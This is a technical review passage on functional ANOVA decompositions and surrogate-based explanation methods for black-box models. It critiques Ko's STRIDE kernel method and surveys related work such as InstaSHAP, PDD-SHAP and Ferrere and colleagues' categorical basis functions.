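Idempotence follows from lean decomposability and operational orthogonality. Iwasawa and Matsumori consider the last requirement debatable, but without it, one could fix absent features at zero, centre the results and still meet the other five.

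Marginal components can fail when features are correlated. Iwasawa and Matsumori use the model x₁·x₂·x₃, where all three features have mean zero, x₁ and x₂ have a covariance of 1, and x₃ is independent of both. If only x₃ is known, the average output is x₃. If x₁ and x₃ are known, the average is zero because x₂ has mean zero. Möbius inversion then gives the pair x₁ and x₃ an interaction of −x₃, which does not depend on x₁. Decomposing −x₃ again would turn it into a main effect, so the method violates both idempotence and operational orthogonality.

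They fix this by changing what they subtract. They start with a rough joint effect for S, decompose it by the same method, and remove its own lower-order components. In the example, the rough effect of x₁ and x₃ is zero, so nothing is removed and the interaction is zero. They prove that this procedure meets all six requirements whenever the rough effects satisfy three conditions. A rough effect must contain no joint effect that the model lacks, it must preserve the joint effect of any model that uses only the features in S, and for independent features it must agree with marginal averaging apart from lower-order terms.

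Accumulated local effects fit this recipe. For a pair, the rough effect comes from measuring how much the slope in x₁ changes with x₂, averaging this over cases with similar values of both, and adding up the results across the grid. For the toy function with correlation 0.3, the change in slope is 2 everywhere, so the rough effect is 2·x₁·x₂, apart from terms that the next step removes. Its own constant and main effects are 0.6, 0.3·(x₁² − 1) and 0.3·(x₂² − 1). Subtracting them leaves

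f₁₂ = 2·x₁·x₂ − 0.6 − 0.3·(x₁² − 1) − 0.3·(x₂² − 1).

At (1, −0.7) the interaction is −1.847. Added to the constant 0.6 and the main effects 1 and −0.853, it gives the prediction, −1.1. The variance of the interaction is 3.31, between the hierarchical value of 3.04 and the marginal value of 4.36.

If a model is purely additive, accumulated local effects recover its curves exactly, apart from centring and errors from the width of the intervals. The method needs two queries per row for each feature and four for each pair of features. With 1,000 rows and 20 features, that is 800,000 queries for all the single-feature and pairwise components. This is far more than a least-squares surrogate needs, but the analyst runs them only once.

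Iwasawa and Matsumori reject functional ANOVA for correlated features because it may not return x₁ and x₂ as the main effects of x₁ + x₂. The objection holds for conditional averages, which give x₁ a main effect of 2·x₁ in their example. They also apply it to Hooker's generalized version, but the objection does not hold under hierarchical orthogonality as defined earlier. Under that definition, x₁ and x₂ are valid components and no interaction remains. Whenever the hierarchical decomposition is unique, it meets all six requirements.

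However, a surrogate that stops at a low order can lose this advantage. Let x₁ and x₂ be independent and equally likely to be −1 or 1, let x₃ equal their product 90% of the time, and let the model return x₁·x₂. The best surrogate with only main effects is 0.8·x₃, with an R² of 0.64. It attributes the model's output entirely to a feature that the model never uses. MID with pairs corrects this by returning only the interaction x₁·x₂. Stacked orthogonality does not correct it, even with pairs, because it assigns everything that main effects can reproduce to the main effects. The main effect of x₃ stays at 0.8·x₃, and the pairs sum to x₁·x₂ − 0.8·x₃. The example is artificial, but datasets do contain features like x₃, such as body-mass index, which combines height and weight.

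### Surrogates for fast Shapley values

A surrogate's components also give approximate Shapley values with little extra computation. *PDD-SHAP* (Gevaert and Saeys, 2022) builds a surrogate for this purpose, using 100 background rows and modeling each marginal component up to a chosen order k with a regression tree. To explain a prediction, it looks up the value of each component and splits it equally among that component's features.

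The surrogate was compared with three general-purpose sampling methods, including Kernel SHAP, on the time needed to produce 1,000 explanations of gradient-boosted models. The surrogate's times, given in seconds, include training.

| Dataset | Fastest sampling method | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Census income | 67 | 0.9 | 6.2 | 27 | 85 |
| German credit | 73 | 1.3 | 12 | 78 | 371 |
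| Superconductors | 97 | 3.0 | 120 | – | – |
| Housing | 68 | 0.4 | 1.7 | 4.2 | 8.1 |
| Abalone | 109 | 1.1 | 4.7 | 12 | 19 |

Training takes up almost all of this time. On the census data with k = 2, producing the 1,000 explanations took 0.02 seconds. The surrogate becomes faster overall after about 90 explanations with k = 2 and about 1,250 with k = 4, so it is the slower choice for explaining a single decision.

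Gevaert and Saeys published no accuracy figures, so it is hard to tell how much of the method's speed comes from leaving out interactions. With k = 1, a feature's Shapley value cannot depend on the other features. For the toy function with independent features, a perfect surrogate with k = 1 gives 1 and −0.7 at the usual input, while the true Shapley values are 0.3 and −1.4. Their decomposition also assumes independent features. Still, the method needs only queries to the model, applies to any instance and is fast after training. Because it came out three years before Ko's paper, it weakens the claim that nobody had combined the three properties, unless "efficient" also requires a demonstrated level of accuracy.

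Enouen and Liu (2025), in *InstaSHAP*, take a similar idea further, with conditional instead of marginal averages. An earlier method, FastSHAP, trains a network to output Shapley values directly, so its score for a feature may depend on the whole input in any way. InstaSHAP trains low-order components instead. It draws an instance and a random subset S, and adjusts the components to minimise

E[(v(S) − Σ f_T(x_T))²], summed over all groups T inside S with at most k features.

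The subsets are weighted as in Kernel SHAP. An ordinary additive model only has to match the full prediction, so its interaction terms can absorb main effects. Here the components that use only known features must also add up to v(S), the average prediction given those features, which keeps the main effects separate. Enouen and Liu estimate v(S) with another model, trained to predict with some features masked, and any error in that model carries over into the components.

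In simulations with ten features, InstaSHAP learned the Shapley values more accurately than FastSHAP. Once trained, it explains a prediction in a single pass through the surrogate. Enouen and Liu also compare additive models with ordinary neural networks on real data. The bicycle column gives squared error as a share of the variance, so lower is better. The other columns give accuracy.

| Model | Bicycle rentals (error) | Tree cover | 200 bird species |
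| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neural network | 6.6% | 80.4% | 65.0% |
| Main effects only | 17.4% | 72.4% | 33.2% |
| Low-order interactions | 6.2% | 82.2% | 46.8% |

For images, "main effects" refers to single patches, and the last row uses 3×3 blocks of patches. Low-order models are good enough for the two tabular datasets but far from good enough for the bird images, so additive surrogates are probably a poor choice for image classifiers.

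These figures measure how well each model predicts real outcomes, not how closely its predictions match another model's. Two models with the same accuracy can still disagree on a particular case. Enouen and Liu suggest that Shapley values are generally trustworthy if a model with only main effects matches the black box. By their theorems, such a match is not quite enough when features are correlated, because an additive model can still have conditional interactions, as the model that returned only x₁ did.

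### A good overall fit can miss the instance

Reconstruction R² is an average over the population. If the outputs have variance 1 and R² is 0.95, the residuals have variance 0.05 and a typical size of √0.05, or about 0.22. A residual of that size can be as large as the quantity being explained, which is usually the prediction's distance from the average. The last column of the table assumes normally distributed outputs.

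| Reconstruction R² | Typical residual | Predictions closer to the average than that |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.90 | 0.32 | 25% |
| 0.95 | 0.22 | 18% |
| 0.99 | 0.10 | 8% |
| 0.999 | 0.03 | 2.5% |

So with an R² of 0.95, the surrogate's typical error exceeds the whole deviation from the average for almost one prediction in five.

Residuals are also rarely spread evenly. For example, a medical model might use three independent conditions that each affect 10% of patients. It adds 8.28 to the score of a patient who has all three, is otherwise additive, and has a total output variance of 1. The best possible surrogate with all pairwise terms has an R² of 0.95 and misses only the three-way interaction.

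| Conditions present | Share of patients | Size of the residual |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 72.9% | 0.01 |
| One | 24.3% | 0.07 |
| Two | 2.7% | 0.67 |
| All three | 0.1% | 6.04 |

R² greatly understates the surrogate's accuracy for 97% of patients, but the surrogate is off by six standard deviations for one patient in a thousand. Somebody is most likely to question the scores of these rare patients, and a random test set of 500 would probably include none of them.

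One query to the model at x gives the surrogate's error there, as it did for the components left out of a direct calculation, and the analyst can report this error as an extra line. With only main effects, the best surrogate for the toy function at correlation 0.3 gives a constant of 0.6, 1 for x₁ and −0.981 for x₂, which add up to 0.619. The model predicts −1.1, so the residual is −1.719, which is larger in magnitude than any of the listed effects, and the surrogate's prediction has the wrong sign. Without the extra line, the explanation would look complete. The residual is easy to overlook in midr, because its breakdown plots divide up the surrogate's prediction and not the model's.

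I would treat any residual comparable to the largest reported component as a sign that the explanation has failed for that instance.

A small residual is weaker evidence for an explanation than a large one is against it. In the example where x₃ is a noisy copy of x₁·x₂, suppose all three features equal 1. The surrogate with only main effects predicts 0.8 and the model returns 1, so the residual is only 0.2, but the explanation attributes the prediction to the wrong feature. Changing only x₃ and querying the model again would reveal the mistake, because the output stays the same. Errors in different components can also cancel at x, so checking the residual at a few nearby inputs helps, particularly if the analyst wants to read the slope of a curve.

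The residual is a single number that combines omitted interactions with errors from the grid, the training or the sample of inputs. Refitting with more queries or a finer grid should shrink those errors, but the omitted interactions will remain. The surrogate cannot show which features are involved in those interactions. To find out, the analyst has to fit higher orders or go back to querying subsets at that instance. Querying subsets works only if it treats absent features the same way the surrogate does, because otherwise the new interactions will not add up to the residual.

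## STRIDE and its centred kernels

STRIDE, the method that Ko claimed has all three properties, is also an additive surrogate. It builds its functions from kernels instead of grids or trees. Ko derives the decomposition from a theory of these kernels, but the published algorithm departs from that theory in several places.

### Kernels and their function spaces

A kernel is a symmetric function k(x, t) that measures how similar two values are. The Gaussian kernel, for example, equals 1 when x = t and falls towards 0 as x and t move apart. For a fixed t, its graph is a bump centred at t. A weighted sum of bumps at different positions is a curve. All such curves, together with their limits, form the kernel's function space, known as a reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS).

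This space has two inner products. The L² inner product of g and h is the average of g·h over the data, so it is zero when g and h have mean zero and are uncorrelated. The RKHS inner product is defined so that the inner product of f with the bump at x is f(x). STRIDE's theory uses the L² inner product throughout.

### Centring by subtracting one

Ko starts with one kernel per feature and assumes that its average over t is the same constant for every x. Dividing the kernel by this constant gives a rescaled kernel k_i that always averages 1. For a group of features S, K_S is the product of their rescaled kernels. Ko then removes the lower-order parts recursively:

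centred K_S = K_S − Σ centred K_R, summed over all strict subsets R of S,

starting from 1 for the empty set. For one feature this gives k₁ − 1. For a pair it gives

k₁·k₂ − (k₁ − 1) − (k₂ − 1) − 1 = (k₁ − 1)·(k₂ − 1).

The same thing happens at every order. If we write each k_i as 1 + (k_i − 1) and multiply out the product K_S, we get one term for each subset R of S, namely the product of (k_i − 1) over the features in R. These terms satisfy the recursion, so

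centred K_S = Π (k_i − 1), multiplied over all features i in S.

Each factor averages to zero over its own feature. This same condition makes the usual components uncorrelated when features are independent, so centred kernels for different groups, and any functions built from them, are then uncorrelated too.

The argument fails if the features are correlated. For standardised features, the kernel 1 + x·t has mean 1 over t, so the centred version is x·t. At t = 1, the centred kernels for x₁ and x₂ are x₁ and x₂ themselves, so if the features have a correlation of 0.3, the centred kernels do too.

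The assumption of a constant average is also restrictive. It holds for periodic kernels on uniformly distributed features, where every point has the same surroundings. The Gaussian kernel, one of the standard choices that STRIDE supports, violates it on the same features because a point near the edge has neighbours on only one side. *Optimally-Weighted Estimators of the Maximum Mean Discrepancy for Likelihood-Free Inference* (2023) gives the formula for this case. For features between 0 and 1 and a kernel width of 0.2, the average is 0.50 in the middle of the range and 0.25 at either end. Dividing by the overall average of 0.42 and subtracting 1 would leave a kernel that averages 0.18 in the middle and −0.41 at the ends, so it would not be centred.

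### An earlier construction without that assumption

Durrande, Ginsbourger and colleagues (2011), in *ANOVA kernels and RKHS of zero mean functions for model-based sensitivity analysis*, had already solved this problem. They write m(x) for the average of k(x, t) over t and M for the average of m, and define

k₀(x, t) = k(x, t) − m(x)·m(t)/M.

This averages to zero for any bounded kernel, whether or not the kernel's average is constant. If m equals a constant c everywhere, then k₀ = k − c, which is c times Ko's centred kernel. For a single feature, STRIDE's kernel is therefore a special case of the earlier one, up to scale.

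Ko says that STRIDE improves on the method of Durrande and colleagues by avoiding explicit marginal integration. But their method needs only one-dimensional integrals, and Ko's constants are integrals of the same kind. Durrande and colleagues approximate theirs with sums over 100 points per feature, which takes negligible computation. *A Dictionary of Closed-Form Kernel Mean Embeddings* (2025) lists exact formulas for many combinations of kernel and distribution.

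Durrande and colleagues combine the centred kernels into a single kernel for all the features:

K(x, t) = Π (1 + k₀), multiplied over all d features.

This kernel expands into a term for each of the 2^d groups, but computing it takes only about d multiplications. A regression with this kernel therefore fits interactions of all orders at once without listing them. Each component can then be computed directly from the fitted weights, using the same kind of formula that Mohammadi and colleagues later used for Shapley values. This approach is subset-free in a stronger sense than STRIDE's published algorithm, which adds a separate block of columns for each pair.

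In one test, Durrande and colleagues fitted such a model to 20 evaluations of a function of two variables. The fitted components averaged zero to within 10⁻¹⁴. Without centring, the same kernel gave averages from about −0.1 to 0.3.

A harder test used 50 evaluations of a function with five variables, two of them nearly irrelevant. The table gives each component's share of the output variance, averaged over 50 repetitions.

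| Component | True share | Matérn kernel | Gaussian kernel |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| x₁ | 43% | 44% | 33% |
| x₂ | 24% | 24% | 19% |
| x₃ | 19% | 19% | 14% |
| x₁ and x₂ | 6% | 1% | 1% |
| x₁ and x₃ | 4% | 1% | 2% |
| x₂ and x₃ | 3% | 1% | 3% |

The Matérn kernel, which allows rougher functions than the Gaussian one, recovered the main effects well but missed most of the interactions. Durrande and colleagues attribute the Gaussian kernel's poor results to the function's sharp corners, which a very smooth kernel cannot reproduce. Random forests, whose outputs jump at every threshold, might well cause the same difficulty.

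Durrande and colleagues only wanted population summaries, for simulations that are expensive to run. But their method needs only outputs at chosen inputs, and it produces component functions that anyone can evaluate at a single x. Its main practical limit is the number of queries it can use, because the regression works with a matrix with one row and one column per query. STRIDE's low-rank approximation improves on this.

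Other researchers have continued this line of work within Gaussian processes. *Additive Gaussian Processes Revisited* (2022) uses centred kernels to build models that have only a few low-dimensional terms but match or beat the accuracy of black-box models. According to *Don't Get Your Kroneckers in a Twist* (2026), including high-order terms in such kernels is usually neither possible nor necessary.

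### A formula that is not a projection

Ko's central formula says how to get a component from the model's outputs:

f_S(x_S) = average of f(t) · centred K_S(x_S, t_S) over the distribution of t.

If this were correct, an analyst could estimate any component with a single average and no regression. The toy function x₁ + x₂ + 2·x₁·x₂ seems to confirm it. With independent standardised features of limited range and the kernel 1 + x·t, the formula returns the correct components, x₁, x₂ and 2·x₁·x₂.

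If the kernel is instead 1 + ½·x·t, it still averages 1 and generates the same function space, the straight lines. The components should not change, but the formula returns ½·x₁, ½·x₂ and ½·x₁·x₂. At (1, −0.7) these add up to −0.2, while the model predicts −1.1.

This follows from the kernel's eigenfunctions. When we multiply an eigenfunction by the centred kernel and average, it keeps its shape and is only scaled by a factor λ, its eigenvalue. Here x is an eigenfunction with λ = ½. The product x₁·x₂ has eigenvalue ½·½ = ¼, so the interaction shrinks even more than the main effects. In general, the formula multiplies each eigenfunction in f by its own λ. A projection would leave every function in the space unchanged, so the formula can be a projection only if every nonzero eigenvalue is 1.

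A bounded kernel that can approximate any function of a continuous feature cannot meet this requirement. Its eigenvalues have a finite sum, so only finitely many can equal 1, but infinitely many are nonzero, and these must shrink towards zero. Ko assumes bounded kernels and appeals to this approximation property to cover all functions, so the formula fails in the setting Ko has in mind. It would smooth f, suppressing its finer details most.

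The formula would be correct for functions in the RKHS if it used the RKHS inner product, because the inner product of a function with a kernel returns the function's value. Ko may have carried the formula over from that setting. *Semi-Supervised Kernel Ridge Fréchet Regression* (2026) distinguishes the two inner products. An eigenfunction φ scaled to length 1 in L² must be multiplied by √λ to have length 1 in the RKHS. Using the RKHS inner product in practice requires fitting a function first, because it is not a simple average of model outputs.

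The error does not affect Ko's results on orthogonality and uniqueness, which require only true projections. It also does not affect the experiments, because the algorithm doesn't use the formula.

### What the algorithm does

The published algorithm is a regression:

1. Query the model at all n rows of the data and subtract the average output.
2. For each feature, build a small set of columns that approximates its kernel, then centre and rescale them. One common way is to choose a few landmark values and record how similar each row is to each landmark.
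3. Select some pairs of features with a quick proxy score.
4. For each selected pair, multiply the columns of the two features together and remove the part that lower-order terms can reproduce.
5. Fit one weight per column by least squares, with a penalty on large weights.
6. Add up the weighted columns that belong to each feature or pair. The results are the main effects and interactions.

If each feature had ten columns and each pair had 25, a model with 20 features and 30 selected pairs would need 950 weights. A regression of that size on several thousand rows takes very little time. The least-squares fit also corrects the scale, which removes the shrinkage by λ, although the penalty causes some shrinkage too. Because the program centres the columns on the actual data, the kernel's average need not be constant.

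STRIDE is therefore "subset-enumeration-free" only in the sense that a centred kernel gives a component without first computing the smaller ones. A complete decomposition of 90 features would still have 2^90 components. The algorithm avoids computing them all by omitting every interaction of three or more features and some or most of the 4,005 pairs. Ko's overview of explanation methods describes STRIDE as capturing high-order interactions, but the published steps include no interactions beyond pairs.

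Ko suggests choosing pairs by "a dependence score" but doesn't specify what it should measure. If it measures how strongly two features depend on each other, it is zero for every pair when the features are independent, as the theory assumes they are. It would then give no reason to include the pair x₁ and x₂, whose interaction accounts for two thirds of the variance of the toy function. A score that relates the product of two features to the model's output would do much better.

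Step 4 is also ambiguous, which matters when features are correlated. If the program removes only what the main effects of the interaction's two features can reproduce, the result satisfies hierarchical orthogonality. If it removes what any feature's main effect can reproduce, the result is closer to stacked orthogonality, and the interaction may depend on more than two features.

### Tests on ten datasets

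Ko compared STRIDE with TreeSHAP on ten public datasets, using random forests of 200 trees, each at most six levels deep. All runs used a MacBook Air without GPU acceleration, and the figures below are averages over ten random seeds. The last column compares the two methods' feature rankings by average absolute attribution (1 means identical rankings).

| Dataset | Features | STRIDE (s) | TreeSHAP (s) | Speedup | Reconstruction R² | Rank correlation |
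| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Breast cancer | 30 | 0.069 | 0.038 | 0.6 | 0.999 | 0.74 |
| Heart disease | 13 | 0.030 | 0.048 | 1.6 | 0.999 | 0.87 |
| Diabetes | 10 | 0.041 | 0.116 | 3.0 | 0.993 | 0.75 |
| Credit default | 23 | 1.609 | 11.679 | 7.3 | 0.988 | 0.95 |
| Online shoppers | 25 | 1.039 | 3.914 | 3.8 | 0.965 | 0.90 |
| German credit | 57 | 0.131 | 0.240 | 1.9 | 0.958 | 0.84 |
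| Abalone | 10 | 0.418 | 1.084 | 2.6 | 0.958 | 0.88 |
| California housing | 8 | 0.550 | 5.331 | 9.7 | 0.932 | 0.96 |
| Red wine quality | 11 | 0.624 | 1.848 | 3.0 | 0.903 | 0.80 |
| Song release year | 90 | 72.613 | 168.976 | 2.3 | 0.808 | 0.55 |

The median of these speedups is 2.8, slightly below the 3.0 in Ko's abstract. The R² values average 0.95, slightly above the 0.93 in an online summary of the paper.

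STRIDE was faster than TreeSHAP on nine of the ten datasets, which is respectable for a method that doesn't use the trees' internal structure. But the two programs compute different things. TreeSHAP returns scores that add up to each prediction, while STRIDE returns approximate functions that it can reuse for new cases. The speed ratio also depends on the number of trees, because TreeSHAP's running time is proportional to it, whereas STRIDE's regression takes equally long for any model once the model's outputs are available. With 20 trees instead of 200, TreeSHAP would probably have been faster in most of these comparisons.

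TreeSHAP is also not the fastest tree method, as the FastPD timings showed. Bénard's TreeHFD would be a closer match to STRIDE, since it also returns component functions.

The R² values need careful interpretation. The three highest come from the three datasets on which STRIDE ran fastest, which are presumably among the smallest. A regression with many columns can fit a few hundred outputs closely without finding the right functions. Ko does not say whether R² was calculated on separate rows from those used for the fit.

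On the song data, the typical residual is √0.192, or 0.44 standard deviations of the forest's output. If the outputs are roughly normal, about a third of the songs have predictions that differ from the average by no more than this typical error. The error could come from omitted pairs, higher-order interactions or the penalty.

Ko attributes the low rank correlation on this dataset to unstable attributions when the signal is weak. A simpler explanation is that the surrogate misses a fifth of the variance and therefore ranks the features differently. The breast cancer result is more interesting because STRIDE reproduces almost all of the variance there but still ranks the features differently from TreeSHAP. Many features in that dataset are strongly correlated (the radius, perimeter and area of cell nuclei, for example), so quite different sums of functions can produce nearly the same outputs.

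### California housing and component surgery

For the forest that predicts Californian house prices, Ko presents a heatmap that colours each pair of features blue for redundancy or red for synergy. Latitude and longitude appear strongly redundant, while longitude and population appear synergistic. Ko connects this synergy with expensive, densely populated areas on the coast. However, a centred interaction averages zero, so it raises some predictions and lowers others, and a single colour cannot show which combinations of longitude and population raise the predicted price. Ko also gives no formula for the colours.

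In a second analysis, Ko increases the median income of a district and finds that the contributions of latitude and longitude shrink. Ko concludes that the forest uses location as a proxy for income. In an additive decomposition, though, the main effects of latitude and longitude do not depend on income, so the shrinkage must come from interactions between income and location. This is separate from using location as a proxy, which a model can do without any interactions.

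The third analysis, which Ko calls component surgery, measures how much one interaction contributes to accuracy. Ko subtracts the fitted component f_ij of the pair with the greatest impact from the forest's predictions, then compares the result with actual house prices. The forest's test R² fell by 0.0232 on average, with a spread of 0.0035. Ko describes such interactions as "critical, load-bearing components of the model's logic".

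A short calculation puts this number in context. If the forest's errors are uncorrelated with f_ij, subtracting f_ij increases the mean squared error by the variance of f_ij. So

fall in R² = variance of f_ij / variance of house prices.

The interaction's variance is thus about 2.3% of the variance of house prices. This figure is useful, but it is close to the variance shares that Durrande and colleagues computed, and "load-bearing" seems a strong word for the interaction.

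A fall in R² cannot confirm that the surrogate found a real interaction, because subtracting any other function with the same variance, even random noise, would lower R² by the same amount as long as it was uncorrelated with the errors. To check whether the interaction is real, an analyst can query the forest, changing the two features separately and then together. The change in prediction when both features move should differ from the sum of the separate changes by the amount implied by f_ij.

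Ko believes this was the first measurement of how a single high-order interaction affects a black-box model's performance, although the interaction involves only two features, the lowest possible order. Hiabu and colleagues had already deleted components from a model to remove the effect of sex from predicted salaries, but they measured the difference between groups, not the loss of accuracy.

### How far the evidence for model-agnosticism goes

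STRIDE is model-agnostic because it uses only the model's outputs. Ko tested it only on random forests and acknowledges that its accuracy on other models is an open question. The depth-6 forests are a fairly favourable case in one respect, because no tree can contain an interaction of more than six features. The nearest-neighbour classifiers that Bordt and von Luxburg examined had far more high-order interaction, and a surrogate limited to pairs would probably reproduce them less well. STRIDE might do better on a smooth neural network with mostly low-order effects than it did on the forests, because its kernels are also smooth.

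A comparison with other query-only methods would show what the kernels contribute. The grid-based midr package needed 2.5 to 5 seconds for eight features, all 28 pairs and 10,000 rows. STRIDE took 0.55 seconds on the Californian data, which also have eight features, but Ko does not report how many rows or pairs this covered, and the computers differed. If both methods used the same outputs and list of pairs, their R² on new rows would be comparable. The same test could include Schmid's neural surrogate.

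STRIDE's natural competitors for computing Shapley values are regressions on sampled subsets. *PolySHAP* (Fumagalli et al., 2026) adds interaction terms to the regression behind Kernel SHAP. It proves that the common technique of sampling each subset together with its complement gives exactly the same Shapley values as including all pairwise terms, without having to fit them. An analyst who wants only one score per feature can therefore get the benefit of pairwise terms from a standard method, so the reason to use STRIDE instead is its component functions.

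Ko's experiments test those functions least. R² measures only their sum, and the rank correlation compares averages with those of a method that has a different target. Bénard's simulation with six correlated features would test the functions directly, because the exact components are known under several definitions. It would also show which definition's components STRIDE estimates when its independence assumption fails.

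No independent group seems to have run such a test. Ko posted the paper as a preprint in September 2025, and no replies to it appear to have been published. The online summary lists it under ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference, but the conference's records do not seem to include it.

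## Explicit formulas for correlated features

Ko's centred kernels are uncorrelated with each other only when the features are independent. Baptiste Ferrere and several colleagues have developed a method that drops this assumption. For each group of features S, they write down functions that satisfy hierarchical orthogonality under the actual distribution of the data. An analyst then fits a weighted sum of all these functions to the model's outputs, and the terms that belong to S add up to f_S. The first paper, from October 2025, covers binary features, and two papers from 2026 extend the method to categorical and continuous features.

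### Yes-or-no features

For a group S of features that are 0 or 1, the parity function χ_S equals +1 if an even number of them are 1, and −1 otherwise. Any function of such features is a weighted sum of parity functions, and when all combinations of values are equally likely, the term for S is the component f_S. SPEX uses the same expansion for masked words.

This breaks down when some combinations are more common than others. If two features agree 80% of the time, χ₁₂ is +1 in 80% of cases and −1 in the rest, so it averages 0.6, but an interaction has to average zero. *Fourier Analysis on the Boolean Hypercube via Hoeffding Functional Decomposition* fixes this by dividing by a probability:

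ψ_S(x) = χ_S(x) / (2^|S| · p_S(x_S)),

where p_S(x_S) is the share of cases with the same values as x on the features in S. A combination's contribution to the average of ψ₁₂ is its share multiplied by ±1/(4 · share), which is ±¼ however common the combination is. Two contributions are positive and two are negative, so they cancel.

The table applies this to the model from the earlier comparison of tree layouts, which returns 1 only if both features are 1.

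| x₁, x₂ | Share of cases | ψ₁ | ψ₂ | ψ₁₂ | Model output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0, 0 | 0.4 | 1 | 1 | 0.625 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0.1 | 1 | −1 | −2.5 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0.1 | −1 | 1 | −2.5 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 0.4 | −1 | −1 | 0.625 | 1 |

The four rows give four equations, whose only solution is 0.4 for the constant, −0.25 for both ψ₁ and ψ₂, and 0.16 for ψ₁₂. At (1, 1) the terms are 0.4, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.1, which are the hierarchical components given earlier. Purification took several rounds to reduce the interaction to 0.1.

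ψ₁ and ψ₂ have a correlation of 0.6, just like the features themselves. Hierarchical orthogonality allows this, but it means that a single average no longer gives each weight, as it does when all combinations are equally likely. The analyst has to solve for all the weights together.

With d features there are 2^d weights, so Ferrere and colleagues stopped at main effects or pairwise interactions in their experiments. They also penalised large weights, which sets many weights to zero. They recoded each categorical feature as yes-or-no columns and fitted the functions to the outputs of tree ensembles and neural networks.

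| Dataset | Columns | Highest order | R², tree ensemble | R², neural network | Time for trees (s) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Protein variants (Entacmaea) | 13 | 2 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.03 |
| Chess endgames | 35 | 1 | 0.90 | – | 0.02 |
| Graphics-card settings | 40 | 2 | 0.87 | 0.79 | 35 |
| Protein variants (GB1) | 80 | 2 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 118 |
| Mushrooms | 116 | 1 | 1.00 | – | 0.18 |
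| Green fluorescent protein | 233 | 1 | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.65 |

As the last row shows, a high R² for the decomposition doesn't mean that the model predicts the real measurements well. The trees in that row predicted them poorly, with an R² of 0.59, yet main effects reproduced the trees' outputs almost completely. The neural network was more accurate, at 0.72, but main effects missed more than a quarter of the variance of its outputs. On GB1, even pairs left out a third of the variance for both models.

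### Features with several categories

If a categorical variable is recoded as yes-or-no columns, interactions between those columns have no meaning. For example, nobody is both a former and a current smoker, so those two columns never both equal 1. *Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2026) therefore keeps each categorical variable as one feature.

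They pick one category of each feature as its reference. A basis function for the group S then needs one other category z_i for each feature in S:

φ(x) = Π ([x_i = z_i] − [x_i = reference]) / p_S(x_S), multiplied over all features i in S,

where the square brackets again equal 1 or 0. A feature with N categories has N − 1 such functions of its own. Counting all groups, there are exactly as many functions as cells in the full table of combinations.

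Take an invented model that predicts a patient's percentage risk of heart disease from smoking and exercise. There are six cells and six functions: the constant, two for smoking, one for exercise and two for the pair. With current smokers and inactive patients as the references, the pair function for never-smokers and active patients has these values:

- 1/0.4 = 2.5 for active never-smokers
- −1/0.1 = −10 for inactive never-smokers
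- −1/0.1 = −10 for active current smokers
- 1/0.2 = 5 for inactive current smokers
- 0 for all former smokers

Solving the six equations gives this function a weight of 0.4 and the other pair function a weight of zero. The constant is 10, and the remaining components are as follows.

| Smoking | Exercise | Share of patients | Prediction | Main effect of smoking | Main effect of exercise | Interaction |
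| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Never | Active | 0.4 | 6 | −3 | −2 | 1 |
| Never | Inactive | 0.1 | 6 | −3 | 3 | −4 |
| Former | Active | 0.1 | 8 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| Former | Inactive | 0.1 | 13 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Current | Active | 0.1 | 9 | 5 | −2 | −4 |
| Current | Inactive | 0.2 | 20 | 5 | 3 | 2 |

The interaction averages zero among never-smokers, because 0.4·1 − 0.1·4 = 0, and it also averages zero within every other row and column. The interaction is 2 for an inactive current smoker. Marginal averaging would make it 5 for the same patient, and conditional averaging would make it −1.08, so even the sign depends on the definition.

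For real models, Ferrere and colleagues write the equations in terms of averages over the data. They average the product of the model's output and each basis function, and the product of each pair of basis functions, then solve the resulting linear system. This took 0.5 seconds for a dataset on cars with 1,728 cells and 54 seconds for one on nursery-school applications with 12,960. Exact solutions become impractical at around that size.

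### When some combinations never occur

In most datasets, nearly all cells are empty. The mushroom data have 22 categorical features and about 10^14 possible combinations, but only 8,124 rows. When there are far more functions than observed cells, as here, many different sets of weights reproduce the model equally well.

The published algorithm goes through the functions in order, starting with the constant, the single features and the pairs. It keeps a function only if the ones already kept cannot reproduce it on the data, and it stops when it has one function per observed cell or reaches a limit set by the user. This favours low orders, which is reasonable. It also makes the result depend on the order of the columns. In one synthetic test the model is

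sign(x₁ − x₂ + 0.5·x₃),

and x₂ and x₃ are always equal. The algorithm attributed their joint effect entirely to x₂, simply because x₂ comes first. The midr package would split such an effect between the two.

Ferrere and colleagues also state that their functions remain hierarchically orthogonal when combinations are missing. This is wrong in general, as a small change to the smoking table shows. Suppose no current smoker in the data is inactive. The pair function above now has only three non-zero cells, which contribute +1, −1 and −1 to its average, whatever their shares. Its average is −1 instead of 0, so it is not even centred. The function is still required, because representing the five remaining cells takes five functions, and the constant and single-feature functions supply only four.

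If former smokers were the reference category instead, the corresponding function would involve only cells that exist, and it would average zero. The components can therefore depend on an arbitrary choice of reference category. The proof sums over all the relevant cells as if each occurred. The yes-or-no version has the same problem, although its proof is explicitly limited to data in which every combination occurs. Main effects avoid this problem as long as every category appears at least once.

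For the mushroom classifier this hardly matters, since main effects alone reproduced its outputs almost perfectly in 0.3 seconds. They reproduced much less of the variance for other models: 45% for a random forest that predicts the outcome of Connect-4 games, 36% for a neural network trained on results of the video game Dota 2, and 0.3% for a model that classifies poker hands. The poker result makes sense, because a single card gives almost no information about whether the hand contains a pair.

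After including 5,000 functions for the poker model, Ferrere and colleagues found that each card's rank received about 18% of the total importance and each suit about 2%. This fits the rules of poker, where suits matter only for a few rare hands. Attention rollout, which estimates importance from the model's attention weights, gave 13% to each rank and 7% to each suit.

Higher accuracy requires more functions and more computing time. In a test on images of handwritten digits, reduced to 784 black or white pixels, the decomposition was applied to a network's predicted probability that the digit is a 3. With 674 functions, it reproduced 54% of the variance in 10 seconds. Reaching 86% took 10,000 functions and 15 minutes, even with the search for interactions limited to neighbouring pixels. The decomposition covers all 60,000 images at once.

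### Continuous features

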